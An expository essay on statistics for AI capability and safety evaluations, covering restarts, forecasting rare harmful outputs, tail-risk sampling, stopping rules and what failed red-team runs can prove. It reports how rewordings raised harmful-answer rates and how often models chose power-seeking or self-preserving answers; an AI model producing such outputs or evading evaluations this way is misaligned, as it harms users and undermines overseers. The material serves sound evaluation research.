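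### Restarts and the cost of a new configuration

Computer scientists have long dealt with heavy-tailed waiting times in randomised search. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) discusses Las Vegas algorithms, which always find an answer but take a random amount of time. An unlucky early choice can trap such an algorithm for hours, so it may help to stop after a fixed time and restart with new random choices.

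According to *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is optimal if the distribution of running times is known. If it isn't, they recommend a sequence of cutoffs, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which mixes many short attempts with a few long ones. Programs that solve logic puzzles use the same idea. The sequence's expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the expected time with the best fixed cutoff. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean a chosen cutoff will improve the chance of success on a limited budget.

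In the evaluator's version, the waiting time is the number of runs before a pass, and a restart means drawing a new configuration. Running the same configuration again doesn't count as a restart, because its p stays the same.

The usual theory treats restarts as free, but a new scaffold may take days to build. Suppose each new configuration costs as much as 20 runs. If the evaluator replaces each one after τ failures, the average cost of reaching a pass is

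(20 + average runs per configuration) / (chance that a configuration passes within τ runs).

For the Beta(0.5, 49.5) pool, the best τ is about 54, and the search takes the equivalent of about 208 runs on average. Replacing the configuration after every run would take the equivalent of 2,100. How long to keep a configuration therefore depends heavily on how much effort switching takes. Changing a few words in a prompt takes almost none, so an evaluator should change prompts much more often than scaffolds.

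### Spreading attempts in practice

Meir and colleagues apply the argument for switching between configurations to a pool of problems. Their method, Reset-and-Discard (ReD), gives every unsolved problem one attempt per round and removes problems as the model solves them. They compare it with *solve-to-completion*, which stays on each problem until the model solves it. For a large pool with b below 1, the number of problems solved after t attempts grows only like t^b under solve-to-completion, but in proportion to t under ReD. They also prove that one attempt per problem per round is best, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

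They tested this on 266 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, using stored results from 250 runs of a coding agent on each bug. ReD needed 182 attempts on average to fix 10% of the bugs, while solve-to-completion needed 6,448. Across the targets they report, ReD used 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than solve-to-completion. The estimated b was only 0.12, so the waiting times had a very heavy tail.

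Solve-to-completion is a weak baseline because it can spend the whole budget on one impossible problem. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) uses a stronger baseline that gives every problem the same number of attempts. Its methods also work in rounds and drop a problem once an answer scores above a threshold. On each of three mathematics and programming benchmarks, the largest improvement was about 11 percentage points. An evaluator with many tasks can make an easy improvement by moving runs from finished tasks to unfinished ones. With only one task, there is nothing to drop before the first pass, so the benefit has to come from varying the configuration.

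Labiad and colleagues studied that kind of variation on 1,000 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Another 128 attempts with the same prompt solved about 19% of them, so the model's chance of success on many of the problems was low but not zero. They then trained a smaller model to suggest up to ten ideas for each problem, and divided the 128 attempts among prompts that each contained one idea. This raised the share solved to 39.2%.

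A separate comparison isolates the effect of spreading attempts. The large model solved 22.7% of the problems when all 128 attempts used one randomly chosen idea, and 39.8% when they were spread over ten ideas, although the average success rate of a single attempt stayed between 2.15% and 2.44%. This is the same effect as in the Beta example, where the average number of passes stayed the same but fewer searches ended without a pass.

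The variation has to be relevant to the problem. Ten general hints, such as advice to work backwards, raised the share solved from 19.0% to only 22.6%, and ideas intended for other problems raised it to 23.9%. An evaluator who rewords a prompt arbitrarily may gain little, because the new configurations have nearly the same weaknesses as the old one.

If every set of ideas for a problem fails, a pass/fail reward gives the smaller model's training nothing to compare. Labiad and colleagues trained it on 10,776 other problems that the large model solved in less than 5% of attempts. Rewarding the success rate of the best idea instead of a single pass gave better results early on, but the two rewards gave similar results after about 300 training steps. Each step required 1,024 answers from the large model for every problem in the batch. That would be far too expensive with agent runs at $85 each,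 but may be acceptable for short tasks, especially as the trained model also helped a Llama model it had not been paired with.

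## Can a small sample show which configuration has the most extreme results?

An evaluator who has run each configuration a hundred times may want to know which one would produce the highest score in another ten thousand runs. ExtremeHunter makes this kind of forecast by estimating a power-law tail during the search. Researchers have tried similar forecasts for language models, using measured probabilities instead of pass/fail results.

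Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider a developer who can test a model on about a thousand queries before release, although users will later send it millions. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. They mainly aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries. In bandit terms, a source of queries is a configuration, writing and measuring one query is a run, and the elicitation probability is the score.

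### Extending a straight line

Elicitation probabilities range over many powers of ten and can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to

score = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 10⁻⁸ becomes −2.91, 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The queries stay in the same order, but the new scale has no upper limit. The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m evaluation queries and convert it to a score.
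2. Keep the ten highest scores. With m = 1,000, the highest marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 queries and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b, to these ten points by least squares.
4. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints the wrong sign on b.) Convert the result back to a probability.

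The line would be exact if the scores had an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel class. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the best query might improve in the same way. They also appeal to the limit theorem for maxima, but it allows two forms besides Gumbel.

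### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the tested model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. Calculating this probability takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested two Claude models and their base models, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

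For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The table shows the average error of each method in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of 100.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
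| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row covers the combined risk across queries, which can be high even when the highest elicitation probability of any single query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them produces the harmful output is 63%.

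The straight line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and the straight line made them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

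Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten and the log-normal fit's by only 0.08. Most of the additional queries are ordinary, so they improve a description of typical queries but add little information about the most extreme ones. Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as n grows, but the line's errors don't rise steadily. With 100 evaluation queries, its average error was 2.15 for n = 10,000 and 1.33 for n = 90,000. These averages are noisy because a pool of 100,000 queries allows only one separate test at the larger size.

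A smaller experiment came closer to what an evaluator would measure. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or sometimes 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted how many contained a keyword for useful instructions. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest probability in the evaluation set. But the sampling is expensive. If each output were an agent run at $85, even 100 queries with 100 outputs each would cost $850,000.

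The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. In this test, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and the behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

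### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive generator

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts for a decision much like the one in an extreme bandit. A tester with a fixed amount of computing power wants to find the query with the highest elicitation probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but each one takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power. The tester sees between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model, forecasts the highest elicitation probability each would reach with the whole budget, and then uses only the model with the higher forecast.

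For example, if a Sonnet query costs ten times as much as a Haiku query, the same budget buys either 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. In one case, Sonnet's highest probability was above Haiku's at any given number of queries and also rose faster, but Haiku was correctly forecast to be the better choice because it could write ten times as many queries for the same money.

Across 223 settings, the forecast chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. This nine-point advantage is less certain than it would be with 223 independent tests, because many settings differ only in the budget, the price or the size of the first sample. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time, which is much better than chance, but about one in five of those choices still led to a result more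 than 100 times worse.

Part of the error may come from differences in forecast length. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were slightly too high in this test, and more so for longer forecasts. With 1,000 sample queries from each model, the forecast in the example above extends fifty times beyond the sample for Haiku but only five times for Sonnet, so the error would tend to favour Haiku, the cheaper model.

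Unlike in an extreme bandit, the first sample doesn't count against the test's budget. The rules allow a setting with 1,000 sample queries from each model, a Sonnet price ten times Haiku's, and a budget of 10,000 Haiku queries. Sonnet's sample alone would then cost as much as the entire budget. In an extreme bandit, the sample queries would count toward the limit on runs, but any of them could also produce the best result.

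An equal split of the budget would have been a useful comparison. Suppose the better model would reach a probability of 0.1% with the full budget, and its best score rises by 0.15 for each unit of ln n. With half the budget, it would reach about 0.05%. Splitting the budget would roughly halve the probability in this example, while choosing the wrong model can reduce it by a factor of more than 100. It is therefore safer to use a forecast from a small sample to shift runs toward one configuration than to drop the other.

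### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The main experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes so many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. With k outputs x₁, …, x_k, the estimate is

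(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of that output under the original model and the altered copy.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful output once in 10,000 samples and the altered copy once in five. With 500 samples, the original has a 95% chance of producing none. The copy produces about 100, and if each has a weight P/Q of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. In practice the weights vary widely. If the copy rarely produces an output that the original produces much more often, that output carries a large weight, and the estimate depends heavily on whether it appears in the sample. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original model and use a small set of queries to choose the blend that should give the least error.

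They tested five open models with 313 harmful requests and used a second model to judge the answers. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for rarer outputs because the reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful outputs, where an evaluator would most need the method.

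Errors by the judge matter more as the probabilities get smaller. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. In the same test, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes.

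Their results on rewording are directly relevant to choosing a configuration. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request and found that the estimated probability of a harmful answer could change by several powers of ten. For a subset of 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary samples for the original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the reworded ones. The rewordings with the highest estimates therefore did work better than the originals, but without a comparison with randomly chosen rewordings, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection. The selection took 12,500 samples for each request, or 500 per rewording.

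Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest probability among unseen queries, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%. They put the observed distribution F into the earlier formula 1 − F(x)ⁿ. This needs no assumption about the tail, but it assigns zero chance to an unseen query exceeding the highest observed probability. The test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both parts.

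The method requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through an online service. The experiments cover single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, and an agent's run contains many more decisions over which the weights could vary.

RareTrap, a method introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only a model's answers. It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe results, makes small changes to those prompts, and discards any change that makes the result less severe than the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, prompts that pass three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of the original population. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations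 to estimate how often prompts make a model write excessively long answers, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

RareTrap needs a graded measure of severity, because a pass/fail score with no passes would give it nothing to guide the first round. Its probabilities apply only to its artificial prompts, which it builds from the vocabulary of another language model, and using a different model changes the results. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

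### Why a fit to the tail is fragile

Even if the scores have exactly the assumed exponential tail, the best available estimate of the line's slope from ten points would typically be off by about a third.

For example, with 1,000 evaluation queries, the fitted line passes through the average of its ten points, which corresponds to about one query in 221. Suppose the true score there is −2.5 and rises by 0.15 for each unit of ln n, but the fitted line rises by 0.20. The forecast score is then too high by 0.05 × (ln n − 5.4).

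| Queries n | Error in the score | True elicitation probability | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.006% | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.10% | 0.34% |
| 90,000 | 0.30 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.77 | 29% | 57% |

The error in the score is ten times as large at a billion queries as at a thousand. It would lead the developer to underestimate how many queries it takes to find one that succeeds half the time. The true number is about 44 billion, but the fitted line gives 370 million.

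Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this noise from errors that depend on the model being tested. They also found that the usual way of placing the points tends to make the forecast too high. It puts the highest of 1,000 scores at ln 1,001, or 6.9, but the true rarity of such a score averages 7.5 on that scale. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

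A wrong assumption about the shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. Normally distributed scores belong to the Gumbel class, but their highest values don't follow a straight line at realistic sample sizes. A line through the true 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values of a standard normal distribution, 2.33 and 3.09, predicts 7.7 for the 1-in-a-billion value, which is actually 6.0. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the line's predictions are too low. Ten points can look straight even when the values curve further out.

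The sample may also lack a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the queries are specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 queries has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the sample contains no attacks, the forecast describes only the ordinary queries. A better curve would not help if results on ordinary queries carry no information about the attacks. Nishihara and colleagues' impossibility theorem is based on the same difficulty.

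Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries come from the same population as the sample, and did not test what happens when they don't. In the password example, sampling only the mildest kind of query and forecasting for the others raised the average squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Even a tiny change in the population can matter. If one later query in a million is of a new kind that always succeeds, ten million later queries will almost certainly include at least one of that kind.

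Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the later set was only about eight times the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high, so an evaluator can't correct for the error by always adjusting in the same direction.

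Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until the straight-line forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A developer might use this method to make a model's failures easier to predict, but an evaluator measuring an existing model can't change it first.

### Estimating a ceiling from the best results

If scores have a finite but unknown ceiling, an evaluator might try to estimate it from the highest results. *Records in athletics through extreme-value theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2008) did this for athletics, using top athletes' results to estimate the best possible performance in each of 28 events. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) shows how much data a precise estimate needs.

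They converted times to speeds and ranked them from the fastest down. For a Weibull tail, the highest speeds approximately follow

speed = limit − c × rank^(1/κ),

where κ describes how speeds thin out near the limit and c is a constant. Plotting speed against rank^(1/κ) gives a straight line, and its value at rank zero is the estimated limit. For men, 1/κ was about 0.20, so κ was about 5. The gap between the best performance and the limit then shrinks very slowly, and halving it takes about 32 times as many performances. For uniform scores, doubling the number is enough.

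| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 5,618 | 2,528 |
| Performances | 25,244 | 11,654 |
| World record | 9.58 s | 10.49 s |
| Estimated limit | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |
| 95% lower bound on the limit | 9.49 s | 10.20 s |

The estimates depend somewhat on how many top results go into the fit. Using the top 5% gives 9.54 seconds for men and 10.29 for women. The figures in the table are medians over fits to the top 3% to 7% of results. Einmahl and He also used up to five annual best times per athlete and allowed for differences between athletes, which reduced the variance by about 35%.

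Einmahl and Magnus had only one personal best from each of 970 men. Tilburg University announced their results before publication with an estimated limit of 9.29 seconds, more than a quarter of a second below the later figure. An evaluator with 200 runs has far less data to work with, because the top 5% contains only ten runs, compared with about 1,260 in the men's data. With ten results, the estimate of the tail's shape has a typical error of about 0.3. The men's value is −0.20, and any negative value implies a finite limit, so such a sample couldn't reliably show whether a limit exists, let alone which of two configurations has the higher one.

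The gap between the current record and the estimated limit also varies between events. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) estimates that the fastest possible times in most swimming events are 93% to 95% of the current records, although two women's records were already very close to the limit. The men's 100-metre sprint record is within about 0.2% of its estimated limit. A world record is itself a random extreme, as *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) notes when discussing the points system in swimming, so the current best result alone is a poor guide to the limit.

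These limits also apply only to current conditions. The working paper behind the 2008 study, *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, estimates the ultimate record "given today's state of the art". A new kind of shoe could make a faster time possible. Similarly, a new scaffold could let a model score above its estimated limit, no matter how many runs with the old scaffold went into the estimate.

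## When should the search stop, and what does finding nothing show?

The methods so far start with a fixed budget and use all of it. An evaluator who pays for each run can instead stop early and keep the unspent money. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the best stopping rule for a searcher who knows every distribution in advance.

### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, has a row of closed boxes. Each box holds a random reward X and costs a fee c to open. She can stop at any time, and she keeps only the largest reward she has found. Every box has a *reservation price* z, the value at which the expected gain above z equals the fee:

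E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Each box has its own z, the reward Pandora would already need to hold for opening that box to break even on average. She should open the box with the highest z first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the z of every closed box. Weitzman's full formula also discounts rewards that take time to arrive.

For an evaluator, each possible run is a box, and all runs of one configuration have the same z. The table assumes a penalty of 2 score points per run. The last column shows how long the search lasts on average if the evaluator has only that configuration.

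| Score of one run | Mean | Equation for z | z | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 50 | (100 − z)²/200 = 2 | 80 | 5 |
| 5% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0.05 × (100 − z) = 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0.005 × (1,000 − z) = 2 | 600 | 200 |

An evaluator who has all three configurations should run only the third, until it scores 1,000. This takes 200 runs on average, which subtracts 400 points and leaves a net gain of 600, the same as z. The search would last 5 runs on average without the third configuration, but with it, one search in twenty takes about 600 runs or more. Failures never become a reason to stop, because the evaluator knows that the next run has the same 0.5% chance as the first. But if the rare score were 300, reaching it would still subtract 400 points on average, and the configuration wouldn't be worth a single run.

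Weitzman's example is a firm that can pursue two research projects but will use the result of only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, with a higher average saving. But the firm does slightly better by starting with omega (an expected net saving of 56.3 against 55.9, after discounting), because if omega succeeds, the firm never has to pay for alpha.

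The cost of a run can also change which configuration comes first, as the budget did for configurations A and B. A always scores 50, while B has a 5% chance of scoring 90. At 2 points a run, B comes first, with a z of 50 to A's 48. At 3 points, A comes first, because B's z falls to 30 and A's only to 47. B's usual score of 10 doesn't affect its z in either case, because only scores above z count.

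*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, who cap each score at its configuration's z. They show that no plan's expected net gain can exceed the expected value of the highest capped score. If the evaluator can run each configuration in the table only once, this limit is 51.7 points, and Weitzman's rule reaches it.

The rule assumes that the searcher can make every worthwhile run. Weitzman warns that it can put the boxes in the wrong order if only a limited number can be opened. With one run left and nothing found so far, the evaluator should choose the uniform configuration, which has a mean of 50, over the one that rarely scores 1,000.

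### Stopping rules for language models

Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, extended the reservation-price rule to searchers who learn about several options as they go, and showed that it remains optimal for a large class of learning processes. Two papers from 2025 apply similar ideas to *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Developers usually fix N in advance, which wastes computing power when an early answer is good enough.

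Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box whose score comes from the same unknown distribution. After each answer, their method calculates an upper confidence bound on z, and it stops once the best score exceeds that bound. For exponential scores with mean μ, z = μ × ln(μ/c), so a bound on the mean gives a bound on z. They prove that, while the confidence bounds hold, the method's expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most about μ, apart from logarithmic factors. The bounds start very wide. With a 5% chance of error, their formula adds 50% to the estimated mean for roughly the first 370 answers.

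The experiments used a more practical version, which fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the exponentiated scores to estimate the 99th percentile. Any answer at or above that percentile counts as fully acceptable. This version was tested on 200 prompts, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. At all but the lowest quality targets, it needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same average acceptability.

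The 99th-percentile cap is reasonable for a chatbot, but it removes the large, rare rewards an evaluator is looking for. For the configuration with a 0.5% chance of a reward of 1,000, the 99th percentile is 0, so the first failure would count as fully acceptable.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and spread. It starts with three answers and updates its estimates after each new one. It stops when the expected gain from continuing, including the value of what later answers would reveal about the distribution, is no more than the penalty for generating another answer. A table calculated in advance makes this comparison fast. The results below are from three mathematics benchmarks, with a maximum of 32 answers.

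| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, best of 32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Average answers, BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON generated half to five-sixths fewer answers and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The savings depend on scores varying in an ordinary way. On configuration B, the first three runs would all score 10 about 86% of the time. BEACON would then estimate the spread as zero, so another run would appear to have no value, and the search would end before it found a 90. Wan and colleagues argue that a search for the maximum is less sensitive to errors in the lower tail. For the same reason, it is more sensitive to errors in the upper tail. They also mention a version for pass/fail results.

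### When a missed danger costs far more than a run

For a pass/fail test, Weitzman's formula becomes z = R − c/p, where R is the value of a success, c is the cost of a run, and p is the probability that the run succeeds. If R is the same for every configuration, the evaluator should start with the one that has the highest success probability per dollar. A run is worth making as long as p is above c/R. If discovering a dangerous ability before release is worth $10 million and a run costs $85, the break-even p is about 1 in 118,000.

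A real evaluator doesn't know p and must lower their estimate of it after each failure. The best time to stop therefore depends on how small p might be. Suppose the configuration is equally likely to never succeed or to succeed in 1% of runs. With $10 million at stake, the evaluator should stop after about 700 failures, having spent $60,000. With $1 billion at stake, they should still stop after about 1,160 failures, because so many failures make a 1% success rate extremely unlikely.

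Suppose p comes from the Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution in the earlier example, and the evaluator has only this configuration. With $10 million at stake, the search should continue until about 59,000 runs have failed, at a cost of $5 million. Here, raising the stakes tenfold justifies about ten times as many runs, because p could always be smaller than the values the failures have ruled out so far.

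These figures are based on the assumption that a rare ability is as dangerous as a common one. But at the same price per run, an attacker would pay about $8.5 million on average for one success from a configuration that works once in 100,000 runs. An evaluator who lowers R for such abilities can stop searching sooner.

### What a series of failures shows

An evaluator who finds nothing still has to advise on whether the model is safe to release, and for that it helps to know how large p could be. If p is the success probability, 300 runs of one configuration all fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is below 5% for any p above 0.99%, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. After n failures, the bound is

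1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of clean trials needed to show that a rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials must be independent and resemble real use. If a broken tool makes every run fail, 300 failures are no more informative than one.

Many public tests are too small to rule out rare failures of a model's safeguards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test has a 73% chance of finding no harmful response. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 needed to reduce that chance to 5%.

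Spreading runs over many configurations weakens the bound on each one's success rate. If an evaluator runs 20 configurations 15 times each and all 300 runs fail, any single configuration could still have a success rate of 18%. The average rate across the 20 is at most about 1%, but an attacker would use the best configuration.

The 18% bound holds for all 20 configurations at once if the evaluator reports bounds only when every run fails. An evaluator who would also report bounds for configurations with no successes when others succeed could make as many as 20 separate claims, any of which could be wrong. Dividing the 5% chance of error among them raises each bound to 33%. Even without this correction, showing that all 20 success rates are below 1% takes 5,980 runs, or about $508,000 at $85 each.

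A low success rate per attempt may still mean a high risk over a whole campaign. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that a series of failures limits the risk from a campaign only when combined with a model of how failures penalise the attacker. With p at 1% and no penalty for failure, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out, the formula from the first section gives a 2% chance of success, however many attempts the attacker planned. To show that 500 unpenalised attempts have at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would need about 29,200 runs without a success, which would cost $2.5 million.

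### Checking results during the search

Evaluators usually look at results as they arrive and may stop because of them. Stopping this way doesn't affect the bound on p if every run has failed. A configuration with p above 1% has less than a 5% chance of failing its first 299 runs, whether the evaluator planned 299 runs or decided to stop there along the way. The bound for each configuration also holds if a bandit method chose which configuration to run next.

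The problem begins when the evaluator continues after a pass. Suppose p is exactly 1% and the evaluator wants to show that it is lower. The usual 95% upper bound drops below 1% after 299 runs with no passes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. An evaluator who checks at all three points and stops the first time the bound is below 1% has a 9.3% chance of wrongly concluding that p is below 1%. With unlimited checks, that chance approaches 100%.

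A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple version. With an overall chance of error δ, the margin on either side of the observed rate after n runs is

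√(ln(π²n²/(3δ)) / (2n)).

This margin is far too wide for rare successes, because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% success rate would produce. After 300 failures with δ = 0.05, the margin is 16 percentage points, and shrinking it to one point takes about 139,000 runs. An evaluator who expects few passes can do much better by keeping the exact bound and dividing the 5% error probability among the checks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. The first check then requires 368 runs without a success instead of 299.

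Two papers from 2026 offer more refined methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* develops intervals that remain valid when earlier results determine what to test next. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a rule for when to stop sampling answers from a model, with a fixed limit on the chance of certifying the wrong answer as dominant.

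### Configurations that nobody tried

These bounds apply only to the configurations tested. An evaluator can cover more by drawing configurations at random from a large pool. By the rule of 59, 59 draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one configuration from the pool's top 5%. Reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws, just as it takes 299 failures to bound a success rate at 1%.

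Nishihara and colleagues stress that this guarantee is only relative to the pool. In their field, tuning machine-learning models, drawing a setting evenly from a range produces a different pool, with different top results, than drawing it evenly on a logarithmic scale. The top 5% of prompts that one team would write may all fail, while an attacker succeeds with a trick that appears in one prompt in 10,000. Fifty-nine draws would miss that trick 99.4% of the time. Nishihara and colleagues also observe that nobody can tell whether a sophisticated method beats random search without running random search too, which is a reason to reserve some of the budget for random draws.

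Random draws also let the evaluator bound how common an unseen strategy can be, which is the subject of *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). For a rough bound, at most 1/q strategies can each make up a share q or more of the pool, and 300 draws miss any one of them with probability at most (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The probability of missing at least one is therefore at most the product, (1 − q)³⁰⁰/q, which equals 5% when q ≈ 2.2%. After 300 draws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no unseen strategy makes up more than about 2.2% of the pool.

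A search can't test elicitation methods that nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out its best performance. More runs of GPT-4 Turbo in its original set-up would have given a more precise estimate of its 5% success rate, but wouldn't have revealed the 71% it reached with a new scaffold. A ceiling estimated from the best scores has the same weakness, because those scores reflect only the methods already tried.

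One verified pass sets a lower bound on capability, even if the evaluator left out some configurations, but it leaves the success rate very uncertain. With one pass in 300 planned runs, the lower 95% limit on that rate is about 0.017% and the upper 95% limit is about 1.6%.

### When elicitation can limit the risk

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research sets out conditions under which an unsuccessful search can still support an upper bound on risk. The bound covers only the harm that particular people and a particular model could cause in a fixed deployment. The evaluator replaces each possible source of harm with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, measures how well the stand-in does on a test task, and extrapolates to the real risk.

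When the danger comes from people, a red team stands in for the attackers. Redwood calls this *human-bounding elicitation*. It depends on the red team having more skill and labour than the attackers it represents. A hundred full-time contractors may outdo any likely lone terrorist, but they can't represent the whole open-source community. Because scaffolds and training methods improve, Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as new ones appear. This works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, since a developer can't withdraw a model that others have copied.

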